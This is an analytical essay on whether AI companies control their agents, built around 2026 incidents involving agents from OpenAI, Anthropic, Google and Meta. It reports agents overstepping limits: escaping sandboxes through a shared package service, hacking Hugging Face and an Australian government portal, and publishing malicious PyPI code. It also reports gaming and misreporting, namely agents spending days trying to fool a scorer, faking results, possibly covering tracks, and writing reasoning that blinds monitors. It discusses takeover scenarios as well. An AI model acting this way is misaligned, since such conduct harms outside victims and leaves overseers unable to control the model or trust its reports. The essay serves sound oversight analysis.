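People use "rogue" loosely in ordinary English, as in rogue elephants and even rogue waves. Specialists do too. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio included unintentional catastrophes among the scenarios for rogue AI. Anyone who still dislikes the word could use "feral", which *Is AI becoming feral?* (Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, 2026) proposes. That word is useful because it leads readers to ask who let the AI loose, although OpenAI was running its agents the whole time.

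Holding companies to account also doesn't require denying that agents act. Chai and Railton take AI agency seriously and still place responsibility, for the near future, with the producer or the user. Similarly, a dog's owner can be made to pay for a bite without anyone denying that the dog did it.

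## The case that companies do not reliably control their agents

A dog owner who pays for a bite may still be unable to prevent the next one. People who warn that AI companies are losing control of their agents are mostly making this kind of point. They think a company lacks the control that matters if it can switch an agent off but cannot keep it within bounds while it runs. They need not believe that an agent has a will of its own, and some blame the companies more harshly than Desai does.

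### Losing control of something that has no will

*AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) opens with the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988. Within a day it had infected some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, and many of them collapsed under the load. Nobody has suggested that the worm had malicious intent, yet Morris lost control of a program he had written himself.

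The worm shows that people can lose control of a program that isn't rebelling against them. It is a weaker parallel for July 2026, because Morris could not stop the worm once it was running on thousands of computers he could not reach, while OpenAI could have shut its own models down.

In the Associated Press article *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) uses "rogue" in this modest sense, which does not imply that an AI has a will. Scientific American quotes the security expert Alan Woodward, who denies that OpenAI's agents were "really running amok". His denial is compatible with the article's conclusion that powerful AI systems are difficult to contain.

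"Loss of control" also covers problems of very different severity. At the mild end, *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes a gradual erosion of human oversight, in which people dismiss odd behaviour in products as glitches. At the other end, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic incidents into those where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and those where it would be "impossible". The Hugging Face intrusion was in neither catastrophic class, since OpenAI could have ended it by stopping a test. Audiences can easily think of the catastrophic kind when a speaker means the mild kind, so Desai's complaint about misleading language has some merit here too.

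But the mild kind also does damage. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes a case involving Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave. Yue had told her own agent not to act without her approval, but it began deleting her emails in bulk and ignored her repeated orders to stop until she cut it off. She was able to cut it off throughout, but it deleted emails before she did. Desai could reply that Yue should have let the agent read her emails but not delete them. That would have saved the emails, but the agent would then have been unable to clear out her inbox.

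### Sourbut's four types of rogue activity

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI safety, worries that loose talk of "rogue AI" makes people overreact to some dangers and underreact to others. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, published on 9 October, distinguishes four types:

1. Breaking in: an agent gains unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system. Human criminals do this constantly, and cybercrime costs trillions of dollars a year. Sourbut considers it largely manageable, because defenders can look for flaws and repair them before attackers find them.
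2. Breaking out: an agent gets past the barriers of the environment meant to hold it.
3. Full escape: a model gets away from its developer altogether and runs on computers that the developer does not control.
4. Insider infiltration: an AI system working inside an organisation turns its access against that organisation.

The first two have happened, and Sourbut uses the Hugging Face attack as the running example. The other two "remain hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

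An agent can break in, break out or escape without doing the other two. Anthropic's July models broke in but did not break out, since nothing was confining them. OpenAI's agents did both but did not escape. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) says they had "gone rogue" but notes that their weights, the numbers that make up a model, stayed on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could therefore still have shut the agents down, even though they did their damage elsewhere.

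Breaking in and breaking out are therefore evidence against a company's ability to prevent such acts, but the company can still stop the agent. A full escape would end that power too, and Desai's objection to the phrase "beyond the control" would no longer hold. After an infiltration, the organisation could still switch the system off but might not know that it should. OpenAI was in a similar position for several days in July.

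A company can also choose to give up the power to stop a model by publishing its weights for anyone to download. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, told Estonia's public broadcaster in November that such software cannot be contained once released, and that users can remove its safeguards. According to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), Russell suggests that manufacturers build a permanent lock into chips. Desai's assurance that the makers are in charge therefore applies only to models whose makers have kept the weights private.

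Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks people could lose the power to stop an AI even if it hasn't escaped. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto, he imagined a government trying to shut down an AI system that was resisting. The system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other. Ordinary citizens might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or a government or company was abusing the AI. Nothing on that scale has happened. The closest of the 2026 incidents is the UK test in which Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to pressure one software maintainer.

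### Why passing a test is not enough

Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, was a research director at the UK AI Security Institute when it began in 2023. He has since started Evitable, a non-profit that aims to end the race to build superintelligence. In March, months before the Hugging Face intrusion, he cited three cases from three weeks: Yue's emails, an agent that published an attack on an engineer who had rejected its code, and a Chinese agent that diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. He calls this "a pattern", but that overstates the evidence, because three cases can't show how often agents misbehave unless we know how many agents people were running.

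His argument about testing is much better. He says that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Suppose a company examines 141,000 runs, as Anthropic did in July, and finds no intrusions. By a standard rule of statistics, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about three in 141,000, or one in 47,000. That result would barely have ruled out the rate that Anthropic actually found. At that rate, agents doing a million jobs a day would cause about 21 intrusions daily.

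The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the agent's real work. Christiano told his Toronto audience that AI systems can notice when people are testing them, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A clean test record might show only that a model behaves well when it thinks someone is watching.

Tests alone do not prove that an AI system or an aircraft is safe. But engineers also understand why an aircraft's wing stays on, so they can work out which conditions their tests have missed. According to Krueger, nobody understands today's AI this well, because developers "grow" these systems by a process resembling trial and error. Russell also compared AI with aircraft in January, in Handelsblatt's *„Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden"* (2026). Russell said that companies working towards artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever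 people can, should have to prove that it is safe, but admitted that "safe" is hard to define for AI, while it is fairly easy to define for an aircraft.

Krueger also expects that no amount of investment will solve these problems in the foreseeable future. He gives little support for this beyond the failure of a decade of research. His point about tests does not depend on this prediction, but his proposed remedy does. He wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development, which governments would enforce by controlling or eliminating the chips it needs.

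Krueger also wants prosecutors to consider charging people who build such systems with endangerment, even though his headline uses the word "rogue", which Desai fears lets the makers off lightly.

### From today's agents to superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, holds the bleakest version of this view. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability, and that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at everything, would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. It concludes that building one would be lethally dangerous. If researchers do so with anything like present methods, MIRI expects human extinction, although it thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy could still prevent this.

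The first step has a precedent. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, began training with no knowledge of the game. Three days later it played better than any human, without having trained on any human games.

Like Desai, MIRI expects software to pursue the goal it has, whatever that goal leaves out, and its argument does not involve malice. Desai concludes that developers must put the limits in. MIRI thinks that nobody knows how to do this for a superintelligence, and that there might be no chance to recover from the first serious mistake.

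MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* cites OpenAI itself. In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever wrote for the company that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". Their reason was that the main training method of the time works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In that method, people rated a model's answers, and developers trained the model towards the answers that people preferred.

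Leike and Sutskever were writing about systems much smarter than people, which the agents of July 2026 were not. OpenAI could lack a solution for superintelligence and still be able to seal off a hacking test, so the admission does not excuse what happened. But human supervision can break down for more ordinary reasons than superior intelligence, such as the number of messages that OpenAI's agents sent one another.

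### Russell's warnings

"We seem to be in the process, today, of losing control", Russell said at a summit in India in February 2026, according to NDTV's *We Are Losing Control*. Desai cannot easily dismiss Russell, because the essay relies on Russell's textbook for its account of fixed objectives. Russell published the textbook's first edition in 1995 and founded a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley in 2016.

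Russell's example there was Scott Shambaugh, the engineer on Krueger's list, who volunteers as a maintainer of Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs. After Shambaugh rejected an agent's code, a blog post linked to the agent accused him of ego and prejudice. Russell stressed that no human had told the agent to do this. An outsider would find that hard to check, since whoever set the agent up also chose its instructions, so the incident illustrates the danger well but is fairly weak evidence for it.

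Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* describes a podcast interview, given after the Hugging Face intrusion, in which Russell explains more exactly what he means. A "loss-of-control transition" comes when AI is capable enough to achieve its objectives even if they conflict with what people want. An earlier point, which is harder to notice, comes when the time left before that transition is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. If the transition is three years away and a solution would take five, the earlier point has already passed, though nothing has visibly gone wrong. Most people Russell talks to think we have passed that earlier point.

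Nobody can measure either length of time, so this compares two guesses. It does show that Russell can speak of losing control while agreeing that OpenAI can switch off every agent it runs today. The language has not softened since. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* (2026) takes its title from Russell's warning about agents. It appeared in the same month that Russell spoke at the newspaper's summit.

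The textbook is consistent with the warnings. Desai can cite it to show that computer scientists have long known about the problem, but its author does not think they have solved it and still urges developers to build systems that remain uncertain about their goals.

Russell sometimes exaggerates. In the podcast, he says everybody at the companies admits that they are "not really even working on" the control problem, but Anthropic has an alignment science team. His explanation for the slow progress is more persuasive. He argues that a chief executive who held back the next system until it was controllable would lose to competitors, and investors would replace them. In February, Russell said that each of the main chief executives "wants to disarm" but cannot do so "unilaterally" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

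If that is right, the companies are able to stop, but the consequences would be too severe for them to do it. OpenAI's decision in September to pause training of its most capable models is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. The company acted on its own, and Sam Altman was still its chief executive two months later. But a pause is much easier to survive than a permanent halt.

### What employees fear

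On 24 November Axios published the most direct evidence that people inside the companies share these worries. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources said that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. They also said that the models have become difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Researchers have not found a technical solution. Some insiders expect one, while others think the companies should stop training new models.

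Mills gives two technical reasons for the fear. The first is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for passing tests. As models improve, they get better at gaming the rewards, and they may bypass a safety guardrail if cheating scores higher. The second is that monitoring is getting harder. Researchers used to rely on models' written reasoning, where a monitor could spot a plan to break the rules. Sources told Mills that the most advanced models show less of this reasoning and sometimes write a cover story instead.

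The July agents had already shown an interest in what monitors could see. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and spent five days working out how to fool it. If both trends continue, a company will have to improve its safeguards every year to keep the control it already has.

Withholding an unsafe product mainly protects the people who would have used it. The intrusion into Hugging Face was carried out primarily by an internal research model, as OpenAI acknowledges, and that model had never been on sale. Staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it may hold back "even when it costs us". But Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it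 safe". To protect outsiders, a company may have to stop running a model or decide not to train it.

Other critics suspect that the alarm is good for business. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, Higgins (2026) argues that journalists accepted an industry story about the power of agents, when the agents simply "were not properly restricted". Anthropic sold shares to the public that autumn, and a reputation for models too powerful to release probably does not deter investors. Warnings can also influence who makes the rules. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein praises the companies for disclosing the problem and concludes that they must lead the response, which suits them far better than Krueger's conclusion does.

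The suspicion fits executives better than their staff. Some of Mills's sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and some insiders want training to stop, which would be unlikely to help sales. Two dozen anonymous people could be unrepresentative, but more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July, according to Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The letter warns that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research, and that AI abilities could then grow too fast for people to oversee.

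Evidence for the incidents also comes from outside the companies. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and a British government institute reported the case that arose in its own test.

A few of the warnings are specific enough to check. Veiga reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. That year ends in September 2027, but if nothing has happened by then, Amodei could still say that the safeguards prevented it.

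### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that agents broke into other people's systems and that the companies could have switched them off. They disagree about five things:

- Whether anyone had set limits. Desai and Higgins think that the companies left them out or left them loose. OpenAI says that its models "circumvented controls", which implies that there were some.
- Whether models keep to limits they know about. If they do, clearer instructions would prevent much of the trouble. Yue gave her agent a clear instruction, and it deleted her emails anyway.
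- Whether the theory offers a solution. Desai writes as though computer science had the answer, while Russell says that the control problem is unsolved.
- Whether limits on access hold. Desai and Riedl trust servers to turn down improper requests. Sourbut warns that an ingenious attacker can sometimes reach even a system that its owners have cut off from every network.
- Who answers for the damage. Desai points to the companies. Krueger would bring in prosecutors, and Russell accuses governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting companies take such risks with everyone else's lives.

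## Whether limits were missing or broken in OpenAI's incidents

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, and the evaluator METR published an independent investigation. The two reports are strong evidence that limits had been set. They describe agents that often knew about their limits and got past them, and a series of chances to stop the test that OpenAI had missed.

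### The test and its limits

In early July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on the internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The instructions made clear that each agent should use only the vulnerability it had been given and that any other method would count as a fail.

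So the agents had a rule, but METR mentions no explicit order to leave other companies' computers alone, and a defender of Desai could call that a missing limit. Some agents still worked out that those computers were off limits. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", where "HF infra" means Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI also set up barriers. The agents had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI meant them to work alone. But they all used the same Artifactory package service, which does not hide one user's activity from other users. OpenAI relied on it for isolation that, as METR understands it, the software was not designed to provide.

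Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved by the intended route. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An agent given an impossible task had no approved way to return it unsolved.

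Besides the classifiers, two other protections were missing. OpenAI's products give a model standing instructions to stay within bounds, but the test used a lighter, generic set. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but acknowledges that it did not run them on this test. The test's purpose does not justify leaving them out, because a monitor that alerts an engineer does not lower a model's score.

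### Warnings from May to early July

The trouble began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, and around then a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden access.

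On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool alerted staff that something was probing the research network. The responders traced the probing to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. They advised that "stopping the evaluation run was not required". The agents kept using their administrator access until 4 July, when their activity overwhelmed Artifactory and took it down.

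This time OpenAI did more. Over the next two days it took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and built a replacement. But the leaders handling the incident did not realise that agents had been organising through a message board, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The earliest agents in METR's records began at about 21:00 UTC that day. OpenAI dates the first outside connection through the rebuilt service to six minutes past midnight, so the new limits had lasted about three hours.

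Agents had already got through the same service in May and again in June, which further weakens the excuse that the July flaws were new. People at OpenAI knew about both episodes, but apparently the people who needed to connect them did not.

### The intrusion and its discovery

Late on 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within a few hours, more than 50 had joined the exchange. They soon had the answers and could have submitted them for full marks, because OpenAI's scoring program checked only the answers. But some had read in the published paper on ExploitGym that a scorer would also check their methods. Although OpenAI had never switched this check on, the agents spent the next few days trying to defeat it.

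On 9 July one agent got out of its sandbox into the surrounding virtual machine and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, so the agent escaped through Artifactory, a route OpenAI had left open for installing software.

A day later an agent found publicly exposed login details for 14 Hugging Face accounts and passed them on. On 11 July agents used them, together with unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to start running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one foothold to administrator-level control over several groups of servers. In all they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents were looking for information about the scorer. METR's automated analysis detected that motive in 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

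A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI had still not noticed. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

By then agents had turned to OpenAI's research network, where they gained administrator control on 19 July and set off an alert. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had identified the same credentials as stolen. About a day after the alert, OpenAI blocked the test from running at all. It announced its involvement on 21 July.

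### What METR found and what it could not see

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days unpaid at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and a copy of the main message board. The figures of 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack come from these records.

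METR looked for agents that tried to warn a person and found none, though between three and six considered it. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Others decided that reporting was not their task, or raised the matter on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

Some agents did hold back. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. When another suggested using the access they had gained to email the owner of a private dataset, a different agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. But such concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after a different agent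 posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took for authorisation.

The message board also fits poorly with Desai's picture of software pursuing a fixed objective, because by 11 July the agents were no longer pursuing only the goal OpenAI had given them. Agents repeatedly risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others. One with a very large budget left agreed to end its run early after others urged it to. It reasoned that its own chances were already close to zero, so it had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help.

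METR's investigation had large gaps. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period. It did not examine the May incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own network, the company's response or the effect of training. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. OpenAI was also allowed to remove confidential details, and it removed some about how it had trained and used that model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also pointed out that the company had not disclosed everything.

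The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, read most of them. It made mistakes, including failing to describe a plainly deceptive act as deceptive in a summary, and METR cannot rule out that it lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that agents had faked while practising how to fool the scorer. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but it might have missed better ones. These problems matter most for negative findings such as "no agent warned anybody", which depend on a search by an unreliable reader. A quotation in which an agent admits it is out of scope is still good evidence that it knew.

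### Sorting the evidence

| Supports Desai: limits were missing or loose | Counts against Desai: limits existed and agents broke them |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran the test without classifiers, reasoning monitors or its products' standing instructions. | The instructions confined each agent to one vulnerability. |
| Agents that were meant to work alone shared a package service that did not keep them apart. | Agents noticed that Hugging Face was outside their task and mostly attacked it anyway. |
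| That service had its own internet connection. | The agents themselves had no direct connection, and needed previously unknown flaws to get out. |
| Staff saw forbidden internet access in May and let the June run continue. | OpenAI replaced the service and closed the known routes in July, and agents found new ones within hours. |

The right-hand column rules out the simplest version of Desai's claim, that nobody had specified what the agents could not do. The left-hand column supports the conclusion Desai wanted to draw from it, that OpenAI could have done something. On 20 July the company cut off all outgoing network access from the research environment, and it later removed Artifactory from there. It could have done both on 6 July, though this would have delayed the test.

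OpenAI's follow-up experiments also support the view of Eoin Higgins, the journalist who thought the company should simply have told its agents not to hack. When OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software it already uses in its products, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary results. It is unclear how much of the drop came from the instructions and how much from the software.

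A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents might never have found one another, and the attack might then not have happened. But a single agent found the exposed logins, and a single agent first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, so seven might still have been enough. Better instructions would have made the intrusion much less likely, but OpenAI still couldn't have relied on them to prevent it.

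Training was also partly to blame, because OpenAI had unintentionally been rewarding agents for breaking limits. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the test set-up, copied the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it but had no tool for setting the time, so it took control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

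A firm can ban bribery in its handbook and still pay its largest bonuses to the salespeople who bribe, which gives its staff a strong reason to ignore a clear rule. Desai's distinction between specifying limits and leaving them out does not obviously cover this case. OpenAI is still responsible because it designed the rewards, but more rules would not have solved the problem.

### The government websites

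The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to escape their containment first, but the agent that entered an Australian government portal three weeks earlier probably did not. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines when it got into a portal run by Services Australia on 18 June. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent could hardly have done this research without access to public websites, so OpenAI had presumably allowed it some.

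OpenAI had not allowed its agents to enter the restricted part of the Australian government sites. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that the models accessed the sites "in ways they were not authorised to" during internal training and evaluation. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents got through cybersecurity protections. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agents reached both public and non-public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*.

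The portal held Medicare statistics. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that OpenAI's review has since found no evidence that the model reached any individual patient's or client's records. That is reassuring about the harm, but not about the agent's behavior, because the agent may have had no use for patients' records.

This case fits Desai's argument better than the Hugging Face attack does, because the main barrier seems to have belonged to the Australian government, not OpenAI. In a similar case in training on 13 May, an agent with permission to browse the web could not find a file it needed, so it used somebody else's exposed login to search Hugging Face for it. In both cases OpenAI had let an agent onto the internet without making sure that it would behave there. But a login is also a limit, and a human researcher would know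 that finding someone's password does not make it all right to use it.

The agents may also have covered their tracks. According to the security firm Asymmetric Security, they started with simple public-data tasks, then created private accounts and temporary email addresses and tried to erase traces of their activity (The Straits Times, *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*, 2026). The firm could not tell whether the cover-up was deliberate. The Hugging Face agents put great effort into fooling automated scorers and security checks but, as far as METR could tell, very little into deceiving people.

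Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* that researchers and Albanese had revealed further incidents by late September. The case of the American government websites is less certain, since OpenAI denies that its agents breached their security. Until the company or the US government publishes more about what access those agents had, this case is weak evidence for either side.

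OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion a day after working it out, when Hugging Face had already gone public. By contrast, it said nothing for weeks about the German wiki that its agents had used as a message board, Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. It was also slow to tell Services Australia, though some later delays happened inside the Australian government, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A company that is slow to tell its victims deprives them of the chance to protect themselves. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), has since examined how companies should report such incidents.

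### What OpenAI has changed

Some of the fixes are ordinary security engineering. OpenAI now uses technical controls to keep its riskiest research work from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service, which is how the agents got out in July. Two separate layers of network controls would have to fail before such work could reach anything outside. The company shut down the main research model on 25 July and locked away its weights.

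OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Under a rule it announced in August, monitors must read the model's reasoning in every reinforcement learning run and evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in its more powerful Astra class, the rule also covers all other work with tools. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate with hindsight, having improved its monitoring methods while studying the incident. Outside testers had also found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring.

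On 27 June, nobody stopped the test despite an alert. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. OpenAI could already stop its agents, and of all its changes, this new handling of alerts probably does the most to make sure it does so in time.

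White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in October and described new internal measures. Because of the precautions, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and some research had only begun to resume.

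Other changes aim to change how the models behave. OpenAI is rewarding them for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and is training them to distrust instructions from agents that lack the authority to give them. These measures address the causes more directly than a stronger sandbox does, but it is much harder to verify that they work. An engineer can test a network rule by trying to connect, but to test whether a model will give up on an impossible task, OpenAI has to set it many such tasks, and the results may not hold for a task that is too different.

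## Whether models kept to limits in the Anthropic, Google, Meta and UK tests

An agent can give up on an impossible task only if it has a working way to stop. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target during a hacking test, determined that it could no longer finish, and entered a command to end the task. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured it. The model tried to quit seven more times. It also began exploring, got into a stranger's machine, and read one person's private information.

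Anthropic found this case in August, after it had disclosed three others. According to Anthropic's September assessment, all four tests came from the same outside partner and had the same faults. The instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems were in scope or where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

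These errors are good evidence for Desai's argument. People made a false statement and left out a limit, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

Meta's case may have been similar, since the company's August statement concerns a misconfigured test that a third party ran on its model Muse Spark 1.1. Google has acknowledged three intrusions by its model. Both cases are much less documented than those at OpenAI and Anthropic. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites technical reports on the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, but only a company notice for Meta and an NBC News story for Google. The two cases show that the problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders would need to see the models' instructions and transcripts to tell whether the models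 broke a limit or never had one.

### What the Claude models could tell about their surroundings

Anthropic is most worried by the case of Claude Mythos 5, which had to hack a fictional company. According to a document in the exercise, someone there regularly installed a particular Python package. Nobody had registered that package's name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, so the model decided to register it, publish malicious code under it and wait for someone to install it. PyPI was not part of the simulation, but Anthropic thinks this could have been the intended solution if it had been.

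But the model had reached the real PyPI. It needed an email address to open an account there. It looked for a phone number to register one, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, before finding a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new software. One leaked login details, which the model used to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

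The model had plenty of evidence that all this was real. Early on it wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". It also wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, and would not be okay. It then concluded that it was probably in a simulation and carried on.

Anthropic later gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's output had clearly stated this about 1% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because the fresh copies were not given the testers' statement that there was no internet, which could have made the original model less likely to treat the results as real.

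In another experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates. The model then acknowledged in about 88% of replays that its target might be real, up from about 11%. Yet it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the new evidence. It gave up that approach only when Anthropic stated outright that the host was live on the public internet.

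Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it believed was real. Its task was to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. When it failed, it found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' email addresses and deleted an account. Anthropic paused replays of the attack to ask the model about it. In 89% of its answers the model said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that the model was authorised to be there. When Anthropic asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

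The lack of an instruction explains most of Opus 4.7's behavior. The model acted against the company in about 69% of unmodified replays, and a record showing that the business was years old hardly changed that rate. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and nearly all of those replays involved only reading. A firm note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

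The internal research model that broke into a company's application and then backed out had a broken test too. Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for the flag elsewhere. Its retreat was partly luck, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays Anthropic ran from the moment it recognised a real company. Giving the model a way to quit did far more to prevent the attack than its own judgement did. When Anthropic rewrote the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

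### Why Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It has since withdrawn that judgement, saying it had inferred too much about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements about them. According to the September assessment, the misconfiguration exposed the models to the internet, but what they did there resulted from biased reasoning and recklessness.

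Anthropic found no agents trying to hide their actions, cooperating with each other or pursuing a goal beyond the assigned task. But a model can be misaligned without doing any of these things. Similarly, a demolition crew that sees the wrong number on the door and knocks the house down anyway is badly at fault, even if it hides nothing.

Mythos 5 showed slight hints of something worse. When Anthropic asked whether its actions might cause real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when Anthropic promised that the operators would not read the answer. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, the model took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

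Biased reasoning also weakens monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. OpenAI's new monitors also read models' reasoning, so they may have the same weakness.

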